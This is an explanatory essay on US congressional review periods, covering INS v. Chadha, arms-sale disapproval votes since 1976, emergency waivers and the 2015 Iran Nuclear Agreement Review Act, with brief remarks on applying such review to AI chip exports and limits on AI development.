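# Congressional review of sanctions relief and nuclear deals, and its use for AI restraint

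## How a congressional review period works

A congressional review period is a fixed number of days during which a US president may not take an action that he has reported to Congress. During that time, Congress can pass a resolution to block the action. If no such resolution becomes law, the president may go ahead when the period ends. Federal law requires a review period for several kinds of foreign policy decision, including large arms sales, sanctions relief for Iran under a nuclear agreement (the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, or INARA) and sanctions relief for Russia (section 216 of a 2017 sanctions law). Sanctions relief means any easing of sanctions, whether the president ends them, waives them, licenses activity they forbid or removes a name from the sanctions list. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress proposed the same kind of review for exports of advanced AI chips.

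### Why Congress delegates and then wants a say

Sanctions forbid dealings with a foreign government, company or person, and export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad. Congress is poorly placed to write every prohibition and exception into statute, because front companies change their names, much of the evidence is secret, and a president negotiating with Iran or Russia needs something to offer. So Congress usually passes a broad law and lets the president decide who gets relief and when. The president could then lift sanctions in exchange for a deal that most of Congress dislikes. To take the power back, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the same president could veto.

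A legislative veto allowed Congress to overrule an executive decision by a vote that the president could not veto. Depending on the statute, that vote could be taken by one chamber, both chambers or even a single committee. Scholars usually trace the device to 1932, according to *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. President Herbert Hoover wanted authority to reorganize the federal government, and he offered in return to let either chamber reject his plans by a simple vote. Within a year he doubted that this was constitutional. Congress liked the arrangement anyway, and by the early 1980s it had put some version of it into hundreds of statutes.

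### INS v. Chadha

A deportation case made the legislative veto unenforceable. Jagdish Rai Chadha had come to the United States on a student visa and overstayed it. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation under a power Congress had delegated to the attorney general, but the statute let either chamber of Congress reverse such a decision. In December 1975, three days before its deadline, the House reversed the suspensions for Chadha and five other people. It acted without debate or a recorded vote, and members had no printed text in front of them.

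The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that the House could not do this. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, reasoned that the vote amounted to making law because it changed the legal position of people outside Congress, chiefly Chadha. The Constitution allows Congress to make law only by passing the same text in both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Once Congress delegates a power, it must accept how the executive uses it "until that delegation is legislatively altered or revoked". Two weeks later the Court affirmed a lower court's ruling against a veto that required the votes of both chambers, so even a measure passed by both chambers had to go to the president.

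Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that the ruling forced Congress either to write impossibly detailed laws or to hand its lawmaking over to the executive.

The remedy mattered about as much as the holding because it let presidents keep their discretion without the condition Congress had attached to it. The Court struck the veto from the immigration statute but left the attorney general's power in place, and lower courts have generally treated other statutes the same way. Justice William Rehnquist objected because he doubted that Congress would have granted the power without the veto.

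Congress kept two tools. It can require an official to report a planned action and then wait, an arrangement the justices referred to with approval. It can also legislate, which in this setting means passing a joint resolution. A joint resolution passes both chambers and becomes law if the president signs it or if Congress enacts it over his veto. A concurrent resolution also passes both chambers, but it never goes to the president and so lacks the force of law. After 1983 Congress rewrote several older statutes to replace simple and concurrent resolutions with joint ones, according to the House's manual, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The manual's compilation of special procedures of this general kind has 39 headings, including arms exports and Russia sanctions.

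### The Iran war resolution of June 2026

Congress left some of the old provisions in place. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to remove US forces from unauthorized hostilities if Congress directs it by concurrent resolution. Greene (2023), in *War Powers Resolution*, calls this route constitutionally problematic after Chadha, but House members keep using it because it is still the only route that gives them a fast vote on withdrawal. By mid-2023 the House had passed three such resolutions and the Senate had passed none.

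That changed in 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in February. The House passed a concurrent resolution on June 3 directing President Donald Trump to remove US forces from the hostilities, and the Senate adopted it on June 23 by 50 votes to 48, with four Republicans in favor. The CBS News headline, *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026), reflects the usual view that the resolution is symbolic. But *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (East Idaho News, 2026) reports that its sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks, called it binding and promised to explore legal ways to enforce it, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials argued that war powers resolutions are unconstitutional. Meeks has some argument, since Chadha concerned a power that Congress had delegated and his complaint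 is that Congress never authorized this war. However, a court would have to accept that distinction.

If the same senators had passed a joint resolution, Trump could have vetoed it. An override with 98 senators voting would have needed 66 votes, and the measure had 50.

Trump dismissed the Senate vote as "meaningless", according to the South China Morning Post's *Rebuking Trump, US Senate joins House in vote to end Iran war* (2026). But he had complained that the House vote was unpatriotic and came "right in the middle of my final negotiations", according to NPR's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026). So a vote without legal force can at least annoy a president. It is harder to tell from this case whether it can change what he does, because his administration already maintained that the hostilities had ended in April and so, by its own account,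 had nothing to comply with.

### From report to override

The review laws that Congress wrote or rewrote after Chadha follow a common sequence. The president first sends named committees or leaders a report describing the planned action, and the review period then begins. Some statutes count calendar days, while others count only days when Congress is in session, so a nominal 30-day period can last much longer. The president normally may not take the action until the period ends, though Congress can allow a partial or interim step. The Congressional Research Service points out that if Congress lets the whole action take effect immediately, the law becomes only a reporting requirement.

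During the waiting period, a member may introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, which would block the reported action. Under ordinary rules, the resolution could sit in committee until the period ran out. In the Senate it would also face cloture, the vote to end debate, which for most measures needs 60 of the 100 senators. Many review laws therefore contain an expedited procedure, meaning rules that force or speed committee action, debate or a vote. Congress adapted the procedure for joint resolutions on withdrawing troops from its 1976 arms export law. In the Senate, it gives the committee 10 days, after which any supporter of the measure can move to take it away from the committee. Senators cannot debate the motion to bring the measure to the floor, and debate on the measure itself ends after 10 hours. Because debate is limited, the measure can pass by a simple majority without a cloture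 vote.

These fast-track procedures are weaker than they look. They last only for a limited time, after which Congress can still pass the resolution, but only under its regular procedures (Congressional Research Service 2015). They are also rules of each chamber, which either chamber can change whenever it likes. Greene records that the House has several times adopted special rules switching off the fast track for war powers measures, in one case for all those concerning a particular country. Some review laws do not remove the 60-vote hurdle at all.

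If both chambers pass the resolution, the president normally has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A short review period could expire while a disapproval resolution was still on the president's desk. Section 216 therefore lengthens the wait once both chambers have passed the resolution, and again after a veto. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether this is constitutional. The extra days come from a vote that has not become law, which looks similar to what the Court struck down in Chadha, but their only purpose is to let the constitutional procedure finish. Lower courts have reached different results on delays imposed by Congress. Two federal appeals courts upheld a law that paused government contracts when a bidder protested but let officials override the pause. A third struck down a pause that a review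 board, made up mostly of members of Congress, could impose on an airport authority at the board's discretion.

### Who can block whom

If all 100 senators and 435 representatives vote, a joint resolution of disapproval needs 51 senators and 218 representatives to pass. The vice president breaks a 50–50 tie in the Senate, and would presumably side with the administration. Where cloture applies, 60 senators must first agree to end debate, so 41 who refuse can prevent a final vote. An absence has the same effect as a "no" on cloture, because the threshold is three-fifths of the whole Senate rather than of those present.

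The president can then veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. The president's action therefore survives if either 34 senators or 146 representatives support it. Just 34 senators, about 6 percent of the 535 members of Congress, can preserve the action even if all the other 501 members oppose it.

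A president is in a more comfortable position with 41 senators behind him than with 34. With 34, he can sustain a veto, but he has to issue it publicly after majorities in both chambers have voted for the resolution. If 41 senators hold together against cloture, the resolution never reaches his desk and he doesn't have to veto it, though the failed cloture vote is still on the public record. Some statutes remove this protection. The expedited rules for ending a national emergency, for example, aim to let a simple majority reach a final vote in each chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), which leaves the veto as the main obstacle.

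Disapproval resolutions sometimes become law. The Congressional Research Service lists four situations where they can work: a new president may welcome the chance to undo his predecessor's rule, the action may come from a body the president does not control, the president may decide that a veto would be too politically damaging, or opponents may have the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. The first two hardly ever apply to sanctions relief, which is normally the sitting president's own policy, so a resolution blocking it would generally need one of the last two.

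Congress can instead require a joint resolution of approval before the reported action can take effect, so that inaction blocks the president. Under the final version of the law on reorganizing the government, a president's plan took effect only if both chambers passed a resolution approving it within 90 days and the president signed it. That authority lapsed at the end of 1984.

| | Disapproval needed to stop him | Approval needed to let him act |
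|---|---|---|
| Congress does nothing | The president may act | The president may not act |
| Votes that stop him | 67 senators and 290 representatives, over his veto | 51 senators or 218 representatives; 41 senators where cloture applies |
| Votes that let him act | 34 senators or 146 representatives, after a veto; 41 senators without one where cloture applies | 50 senators and the vice president, plus 218 representatives; 60 senators where cloture applies |

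When a proposal needs Congress's approval, the veto no longer matters, because no president would veto permission for his own proposal. By blocking cloture, 41 senators can deny him that approval, whereas under a disapproval rule they could use the same power to protect him. Without an expedited procedure, a committee chair or party leader could also block approval by never scheduling the vote.

Congress doesn't always require approval, partly because the process is slow and a proposal that most members support can die for lack of floor time. There is also a constitutional objection, which so far has been raised mostly against the REINS Act, a bill that would require congressional approval for major regulations. Critics say the bill would revive the legislative veto, because one chamber could kill a rule by withholding its vote. Defenders answer that approval still takes both chambers and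 the president, and that Congress may decline to enact a proposal. No court has ruled on the question, since the bill has never become law. A careful drafter would take away the president's existing power to grant the relief and let him only propose it, because Congress is plainly free to ignore a proposal.

### Delay, disclosure and blocking

A review period can delay an action, force the president to disclose it and face a public vote, or lead to a law that blocks it.

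A review period delays the president's action even if Congress never votes. A president with overwhelming support in Congress still has to wait, unless the statute lets Congress end the period early by approving the action. How much the delay matters depends on the deal. A buyer who expects aircraft in four years will hardly notice 30 days, but the wait might matter a great deal to a government that agreed to stop fighting in return for immediate oil revenue. Members of Congress can also use the time to press for changes.

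Disclosure gives opponents a text and a date to work with, and a forced vote makes members of the president's party take a public position. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, forced the June 2026 vote on the Iran war to put Republicans on record, as ETV Bharat reported in *US Congress Passes Symbolic Iran War Rebuke To Trump* (2026). A forced vote can backfire, because if a disapproval fails, the president can say that Congress had its chance to block the deal and let it stand.

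A check may work even if it is unenforceable. Congress enacted nearly 1,000 more legislative vetoes between the Chadha decision and the end of 2013, according to one count cited by the Congressional Research Service, though that count seems to include budget provisions that Congress repeats every year. Agencies may comply with these vetoes because the committees that wrote them also control the agencies' money. The comparison is limited, because an appropriations committee has less leverage over a president who has staked his foreign policy on an agreement.

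Congress almost never blocks a president's action, so the effect of a review period depends on whether delay and a public vote put enough pressure on a president to change his decision. This matters for AI because a review law protecting limits that the United States had placed on its own AI development would face the same veto, and if the law relied on disapproval, Congress would need the same two-thirds majority.

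## Arms sales since 1976 and the cost of a disapproval vote

Arms sales provide the longest record of how a review period affects presidents. Since the mid-1970s, presidents have had to notify Congress of large sales and then wait before going ahead. Congress has never blocked a sale by passing a resolution of disapproval. It has occasionally got a sale cut back or postponed, most clearly when nearly two-thirds of the Senate was opposed. Committee leaders have had more regular influence through an informal system of advance notice, but that system works only while the executive branch cooperates.

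### What section 36 requires

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify the Speaker of the House and the two foreign affairs committees 30 calendar days before the government makes a formal offer to a foreign buyer or licenses a company to export. The notice period is 15 days for sales to NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. The notice period continues during congressional recesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026).

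The requirement covers only large sales. For most countries, the thresholds are $14 million for major defense equipment and $50 million for other defense articles and services. For the close allies, they are $25 million and $100 million.

For government sales to the close allies, senators who support a disapproval resolution can force it out of committee after five days instead of the usual 10. The act gives House members no way to force a resolution out if the Foreign Affairs Committee doesn't report it.

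The president can also skip the review period without Congress's agreement. He has to state that "an emergency exists" which requires an immediate sale in the interest of national security, and send Congress a detailed justification. Congress included this exception in the original 1974 version of the review, which gave members 20 days to block a sale by concurrent resolution. The 1976 act lengthened the period to 30 days, and in February 1986, after the Chadha decision, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint one.

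### Three hundred resolutions

The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 298 resolutions of disapproval introduced up to November 2024, 171 concurrent and 127 joint. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, gives the usual rounded figure of 300 in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) and agrees that none blocked a sale. The total has risen since November 2024. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026), for example, lists a resolution against sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that a senator introduced in March 2026.

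However, the figure of 300 failures is misleading. Senators introduced 61 of the resolutions on a single day, September 7, 1976, and neither chamber passed any of them. Many of the others are House and Senate versions of the same measure. The resolutions that passed both chambers are more informative. There were six by November 2024, based on that count and the vote tallies in the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022).

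| Sale | Senate vote | House vote | Result | Senate override vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms for Jordan, 1985 | 97–1 | Voice vote | Became law | None |
| Missiles for Saudi Arabia, 1986 | 73–22 | 356–62 | Reagan vetoed it | 66–34 |
| FS-X fighter project with Japan, 1989 | Passed | 241–168 | George H. W. Bush vetoed it | 66–34 |
| Guided bombs for Saudi Arabia, 2019 | 53–45 | 238–190 | Trump vetoed it | 45–40 |
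| Guided bombs for the UAE, 2019 | 51–45 | 238–190 | Trump vetoed it | 45–39 |
| Bomb fuzes for Saudi Arabia, 2019 | 53–45 | 237–190 | Trump vetoed it | 46–41 |

The Jordan resolution led President Ronald Reagan to postpone a major sale until at least early 1986, which the Congressional Research Service treats as a delay rather than a block. The Senate sustained two of the five vetoes by one vote, in 1986 and 1989. In 1989, an override would probably have failed in the House anyway, because only 59 percent of members voting had supported the resolution. In 1986, 85 percent of the House had voted against the sale, so that was the only time Congress was one senator's vote away from stopping an arms sale over a veto.

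### The Saudi missile sale of 1986

Reagan had already fought Congress over Saudi Arabia in 1981, when he proposed selling it AWACS radar surveillance planes. Under the rules at the time, majorities in both chambers could have blocked the sale, and he could not have vetoed their decision. The House voted 301 to 111 for a resolution to block it. Reagan then made written commitments about the sale, and the Senate rejected the resolution 52 to 48. Congress later passed a law requiring him to certify, before delivering the planes, that those commitments had been met.

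By 1986, President Reagan needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto, and he still had trouble finding them. Officials had considered a multibillion-dollar arms package for Saudi Arabia. They cut it to $354 million before sending it to Congress, hoping to avoid a fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Arms OKd by 1 Vote in Senate* (1986). The formal proposal of April 8 covered about 1,700 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, an anti-aircraft missile. In early May, both chambers voted against it by more than two to one.

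According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Saudi Arms Vetoed by Reagan*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the administration was at one point at least 11 votes short of sustaining a veto. Reagan met the Saudi ambassador on May 20. The next day he vetoed the resolution and wrote to Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, that the Saudis had withdrawn their request for Stingers. Reagan (1986) added that he would have to send Congress a new notification if they asked again. Dropping the Stingers reduced the package to $265 million.

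Even then, Reagan had no votes to spare. Two days before the override vote, the White House had commitments from exactly 34 senators, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Reagan hosted 75 senators for breakfast on the day of the vote and met with many of them, while former president Jimmy Carter lobbied on his behalf. On June 5, the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short of the required two-thirds. Eight senators had switched to Reagan's side since May, and four who had missed the first vote also voted with him.

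William Armstrong of Colorado, who cast the deciding vote, said he had switched because Reagan removed the Stingers from the sale. Since Reagan was short of votes when he made the change, Armstrong's statement is very direct evidence of a concession.

It's harder to say how much Congress won. The value of the sale fell by a quarter after the formal notice. Alan Cranston, who led the opposition in the Senate, put the total cut at about 90 percent, but he measured from the early plans and had an obvious interest in a large number. The Saudis also already had Stingers, so the cut only kept them from getting more. But if officials trimmed the package in advance because they expected a fight in Congress, Congress deserves credit for some of that earlier cut too.

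The vote was politically risky for Reagan's party too. Of the 18 Republican senators running for reelection that year, only four voted with him. Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said many feared they would lose their seats if they supported the sale.

J. James Exon of Nebraska, one of the Democrats who switched, said Congress had already sent the Saudis a signal with its first vote, and that Reagan had since put his national and international prestige on the line. His reasoning should worry anyone relying on disapproval votes, because the first vote made it easier for him to give way on the second.

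### Advance notice and committee holds

Most of the bargaining over arms sales takes place before the formal notice. In February 1976, the Defense Department promised in a letter to Senator Hubert Humphrey that it would give Congress confidential advance notice of major sales. Since 2012, the State Department has given this notice through a "tiered review", in which the two committees hear about a sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notification, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings, look into who will use the weapons, and raise objections.

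The chair or the senior minority member of either committee can place a hold on a sale, and the State Department then generally doesn't send the formal notice until it has dealt with the objection. This gives four people in some ways more power than Congress as a whole. One member of the minority party can hold up a sale that most of Congress supports, whereas a resolution to block a sale needs two-thirds of both chambers to survive a veto. But a hold has no legal force, and the State Department can go ahead despite one.

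Khawam describes what each side gets from the arrangement. The executive branch learns about objections before they become firm, avoids a public argument that could embarrass the foreign buyer, and gives Congress less reason to pass stricter laws. Committee leaders get a say over sales without forcing a floor vote on each one. A president can drop a proposal quietly at this stage, before he has staked any prestige on it.

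The Congressional Research Service says opposition during confidential consultations has changed the timing and contents of some sales, and "may have dissuaded" presidents from formally proposing others. This effect is hard to measure because a sale that a president abandons early may leave no public trace. The list of failed resolutions therefore understates Congress's influence by an unknown amount.

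A failed sale to Pakistan shows some of the pressure Congress can apply without passing a resolution of disapproval. In March 2016, senators voted 71 to 24 to set aside an attempt to force a vote on blocking the sale of eight F-16 fighters. Pakistan had been counting on US military aid, which Congress controlled, to pay for the jets. Members still objected to that use of the aid, and the State Department told Pakistan to find its own money. The offer expired in late May without Pakistan accepting it.

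### The 2019 emergency declaration

On May 24, 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency and sent through 22 pending arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan without a review period. The transfers were worth more than $8 billion, according to *Trump Vetoes Challenge to Arab Arms Sales* (Kessler, 2019). The administration cited tensions with Iran. But committee members had placed holds on 15 of the transfers, six of them for more than a year, according to a later report by the State Department's inspector general cited by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

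Those figures suggest that the emergency was at least partly a way around the holds. The package included an agreement to make parts for guided bombs in Saudi Arabia, and it's hard to see why setting up production couldn't wait 30 days. The administration had some grounds for complaint too, since a single member can use a hold to delay a sale indefinitely without winning a vote.

A bipartisan group of seven senators responded with 22 resolutions, one for each transfer. On June 20, the Senate passed all of them, two by 53 votes to 45 and the other 20 together by 51 to 45. The House passed three, and President Donald Trump vetoed those on July 24. He argued in the White House's *S.J. Res. 37 Veto Message* (2019) that blocking the bombs for the UAE would weaken American competitiveness and damage relationships with allies. Five days later, the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes. Between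 13 and 16 senators missed each vote, presumably because the outcome was already clear.

Trump vetoed the resolutions without giving up any part of the sales, unlike Reagan in 1986. The vote counts probably explain much of the difference. Reagan faced 73 opponents in the Senate and had to win some of them back, while Trump faced at most 53 and could sustain his vetoes without persuading anyone. A majority against a sale is embarrassing, but a president has much more reason to bargain when the opposition nears two-thirds.

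The inspector general concluded in 2020 that the administration had carried out the emergency transfers in accordance with the act, according to Axios' *IG report* (2020). That finding concerns whether officials followed the required steps, which are easy to meet because the president need only declare an emergency and explain why. The same investigation found 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE that fell below the notification thresholds, worth an estimated $11.2 billion, more than the emergency package. The average was under $3 million, so many may have been small orders, but together they amount to a lot of weapons that Congress never formally reviewed.

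### The bypassed hold of February 2025

In February 2025, the Trump administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold. It didn't need an emergency declaration, because a hold is a custom, not a legal requirement. The notice started the 15-day review period for close allies, and the only remedy the act offered opponents was a joint resolution of disapproval.

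Opponents had little hope of passing a resolution of disapproval. In 2024, senators had forced votes on three resolutions against earlier arms sales to Israel, and none got more than 19 votes. The hold had given one committee leader leverage that opponents couldn't reproduce on the floor. There is no sign that the administration reduced the package to get it through.

On February 28, Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the emergency waiver for another sale to Israel, this time of bulldozers and munitions, including 1,000- and 2,000-pound bombs. Within one month, the administration had overridden the informal stage for one package and skipped the formal waiting period for another. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* called the disregard of tiered review a "serious blow to a critical guardrail".

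Presidents of both parties have used the emergency waiver since 2019. Under President Joe Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken invoked it for ammunition for Ukraine in 2022, twice for Israel in December 2023, and twice more for Ukraine in 2024. Rubio used it in March 2026 for Israel, the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait. Another determination, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) of May 12, covered Patriot interceptors for Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, and guided rockets for three countries. Air defenses for Gulf states during a war with Iran fit most people's idea of an emergency much better than a bomb factory does, but the act lets the president decide in both cases.

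When the executive stops respecting holds, Congress can force public votes or threaten to change the law. Khawam writes that after 2019, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency waiver. The waiver still exists, which must make the threat less convincing. Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, proposes replacing the disapproval vote with a required joint resolution of approval for arms exports. That would solve the problem of the veto, but if the emergency waiver stayed as broad, a president could use it to avoid the approval vote too.

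Congress can also pass an ordinary law to stop a sale at any point before delivery, which for aircraft may come years later. This gets harder once a contract exists, because canceling it can damage relations with the buyer and leave the United States liable for breach. After the 1986 vote, some members threatened to block the AWACS planes, which Saudi Arabia still hadn't received. Representative Mel Levine, who had led the House opposition to the missile sale, thought blocking the planes would be even harder, because Congress had already tried to stop that sale and failed.

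### Whether voters punish the president

A disapproval vote might also turn the public against a president. Khawam argues that a similar review of AI chip exports would force an administration to use political capital on every controversial sale. This is plausible, but he does not measure how much.

Political scientists have studied how congressional opposition affects support for a president's actions with survey experiments, in which people read randomly assigned descriptions of an action and say whether they support it. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner, in *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (2017), found that support for unilateral action fell when people learned that members of Congress objected. If this holds outside a survey, Congress can reduce public support for a president's action even when it can't pass a law.

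Their *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), however, found across five experiments in nationally representative surveys that Americans didn't object to unilateral action as such. People mostly judged an action by whether it fitted their party loyalties and policy views. By contrast, Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski's *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018) found in three national experiments that respondents reacted more negatively when a president achieved a policy alone than through legislation. The penalty was greatest among people who shared his goal.

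These results support the idea that objections from Congress can lower a president's public approval somewhat, but they're weak evidence about arms sales or sanctions relief. Every survey respondent is told about the objection, while most voters will never hear about a resolution on bomb fuzes. A president using a review law also differs from one who acts alone, because Congress gave him the authority and had a chance to stop him.

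Concessions to a hostile government probably attract more attention than routine arms sales, so a disapproval vote on them could lower the president's approval more. The drop could be smaller among his own supporters if they take their view of the deal from him. Lower approval affects a sale only if it makes senators in his party afraid to vote with him. That apparently happened with many Republicans in 1986, but Reagan still got the 34 votes he needed.

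## The 2015 Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act and the vote on the nuclear deal

The nuclear deal that President Barack Obama reached with Iran in July 2015 was a much bigger concession than any arms sale. Two months earlier, Congress had passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA), which required Obama to submit any deal for review and wait before easing the sanctions that Congress had imposed. Majorities in both chambers opposed the deal that September, but they fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Obama didn't have to issue one, because 42 senators voted against ending debate.

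### Why Congress wanted a say

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear program in return for relief from US, European and United Nations sanctions. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Obama had no prospect of getting the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, so he made the deal a political commitment, which states what each government intends to do but has no legal force. Nobody signed it. Jonas and Davidson (2022) point out in *A Sheep in Wolf’s Clothing*, an article critical of INARA, that no federal law then required a president even to tell Congress about such a commitment.

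Obama also didn't need a vote to give Iran the sanctions relief promised in the deal. Congress had imposed many of the sanctions by statute, but the same statutes let the president waive them. He would have had to certify that Iran had stopped supporting terrorism and had dismantled its nuclear, chemical, biological and ballistic missile programs to end the main ones permanently. He only had to find that a waiver was in the national interest to waive them temporarily, and then renew the waivers every four to six months. The rest of the relief came from revoking executive orders and taking people and companies off the Treasury's sanctions list.

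Senator Robert Menendez, a Democrat, had written some of the sanctions. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2015) on the review bill in April 2015, he complained that he had never expected a president to waive them wholesale without going back to Congress. The White House had already argued that Congress itself put the waivers in the law. In *White House Chief of Staff Denis McDonough Writes Letter to Senator Corker*, McDonough (2015) agreed that only Congress could terminate the statutory sanctions, but objected that the bill would take away the president's existing waiver powers.

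Both were right about the law they described. Congress had handed over the power, probably without imagining this use of it. With INARA, Congress later tried to attach a condition while Obama was already using the power.

### How Corker and Cardin got past the veto threat

Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced the bill at the end of February 2015. Its 12 sponsors were six Republicans, five Democrats and an independent who sat with the Democrats. The White House threatened a veto within days (Good, 2015, *White House Threatens to Veto Latest Iran Bill*). McDonough repeated the threat on March 14, arguing that the bill would embolden hard-liners in Iran, separate the United States from its negotiating partners, and make it harder for later presidents to reach similar deals. He listed earlier political commitments that Congress had never approved,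 including the 1972 communiqué that opened relations with China and the 2013 plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

Corker's draft, the U.S. Senate's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015), set a 60-day review period. It also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran had not directly supported or carried out a terrorist attack against the United States or an American anywhere in the world. If he couldn't, Congress would get a fast-track vote on restoring sanctions. A terrorist attack could therefore have brought down the deal even if Iran had kept its nuclear commitments. NIAC, an Iranian American group that supported the negotiations, warned that the bill's non-nuclear demands could end the talks.

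Ben Cardin, who had just replaced Menendez as the committee's senior Democrat, negotiated changes with Corker. They removed the terrorism certification but kept a requirement to report on terrorism twice a year. They shortened the basic review period to 30 days and allowed up to 22 more days for a veto and an attempt to override it, for a maximum of 52 days. If Obama submitted a deal between July 10 and September 7, the basic period would return to 60 days, because Congress would be away for much of August.

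On April 14, the committee approved the new version 19 to 0, and the White House dropped its veto threat the same day. Chris Murphy, a Democrat close to the White House, credited the "benign" compromise for the reversal, according to PJ Media's *Unanimous* (2015), but Corker disagreed. Corker told the Washington Examiner that Secretary of State John Kerry was still urging senators to vote against the bill that morning (*Support for Iran bill overwhelms Obama’s opposition*). CNAS's *Senate panel OKs compromise bill on Iran* (2015) reports that Obama gave way once it was clear Democrats overwhelmingly supported the compromise.

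These accounts are more compatible than the senators suggested. Before the changes, the bill appeared to be several votes short of the 67 needed to override a veto, according to HuffPost. The concessions won over the missing Democrats, which made a veto pointless. The White House's veto threat had produced a milder bill, and Corker got it enacted by accepting the changes. Obama's spokesman said the president would sign it, though he was not "particularly thrilled" (Davenport, 2015, *Senate Moves on Iran Bill*).

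Senator John Barrasso tried to restore the terrorism certification but lost in committee, 6 to 13, and again on the Senate floor. Republicans offered more than 60 amendments, and most never got a vote, according to USIP's *Congress Acts*. The Senate passed the bill 98 to 1 on May 7, with only Tom Cotton of Arkansas opposed. The House passed it 400 to 25 a week later, and Obama signed it on May 22.

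Despite the lopsided vote, senators disagreed about the bill's value. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said at the April meeting that the bill turned the Senate's treaty power "on its head". He said a treaty needs 67 senators in favor, while under the bill 34 could be enough to save a deal. He said this gave Congress a role "with very little teeth", but he supported the bill because Congress otherwise had no role.

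### What the law requires

The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (INARA; U.S. Congress, 2015) covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear program that includes the United States or commits it to act, "regardless of the form it takes" and whether or not it is legally binding. This wording ruled out the obvious way to avoid review, which was to argue that a political commitment is not an agreement. The definition also covers annexes, side agreements, implementing materials, technical understandings and related agreements, past or future.

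The president has five calendar days after reaching an agreement to send all of this to four committees in each chamber and to the party leaders. He must include a report from the secretary of state on whether the United States could catch Iran cheating. The report must judge whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has enough access, money, staff and authority to do its part. It must assume that Iran could hide violations by every method the agreement doesn't expressly forbid. The president must also certify that the agreement meets American nonproliferation goals and does not jeopardize the common defense. Congress can't reject the certification, but it commits the president to claims that later events could prove wrong.

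During the review period, the president may not waive, suspend, reduce or decline to apply statutory sanctions on Iran. The ban also covers the time before he submits the agreement, so in theory he gains nothing by withholding it. The law exempts the limited relief Iran was already receiving under the November 2013 interim deal.

If both chambers pass a joint resolution of disapproval, the ban on sanctions relief continues for another 12 days while the president considers the resolution. If he vetoes it, the ban continues for 10 more days while Congress tries to override the veto. Congress can also end the ban early by enacting a resolution of approval.

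An enacted disapproval would have blocked relief from statutory sanctions, including the relief Iran was getting under the interim deal. The agreement would formally have survived, but the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) concluded that Iran would almost certainly have abandoned it. Disapproval would not have affected European or UN sanctions. It also might not have blocked relief from sanctions that rested on executive orders alone, since the ban mentions only statutory sanctions.

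The law contains no expedited procedure for the disapproval resolution, so the resolution needed 60 votes for cloture in the Senate. Congress could have included one, since the same law has a detailed fast track for restoring sanctions later, with no cloture vote. Corker's first draft also lacked an expedited procedure for disapproval, so the omission wasn't a concession he made to the White House in April.

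### The votes of September 2015

The negotiators announced the deal on July 14, four days after the 30-day option had expired. Congress therefore had 60 days to review it, as in Corker's original bill. Obama submitted the documents on July 19, and the review period ran from July 20 to September 17.

The UN Security Council endorsed the deal on the first day of that period. Corker had asked Obama in March whether he planned to go to the Council before Congress, according to Lawfare's *Four Thoughts on Denis McDonough’s Letter to Senator Corker*. McDonough replied that he expected a Council resolution in support of any deal. INARA did nothing to prevent the resolution, so members of Congress were voting on whether the United States should break with a deal the Council had already backed.

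On September 2, Barbara Mikulski of Maryland became the 34th senator to support the deal, which gave Obama enough votes to sustain a veto. The White House kept seeking the seven more supporters it needed to defeat cloture, and it had 42 when the Senate voted.

All 42 belonged to the Democratic caucus. Four Democrats opposed the deal, including Chuck Schumer, who later led the party in the Senate, and supporters had to work hard to prevent more defections (Everett, 2026, *A Trump deal with Iran would likely get a vote in Congress*). Menendez and Cardin, who had done more than any other Democrats to create the review, also opposed the deal.

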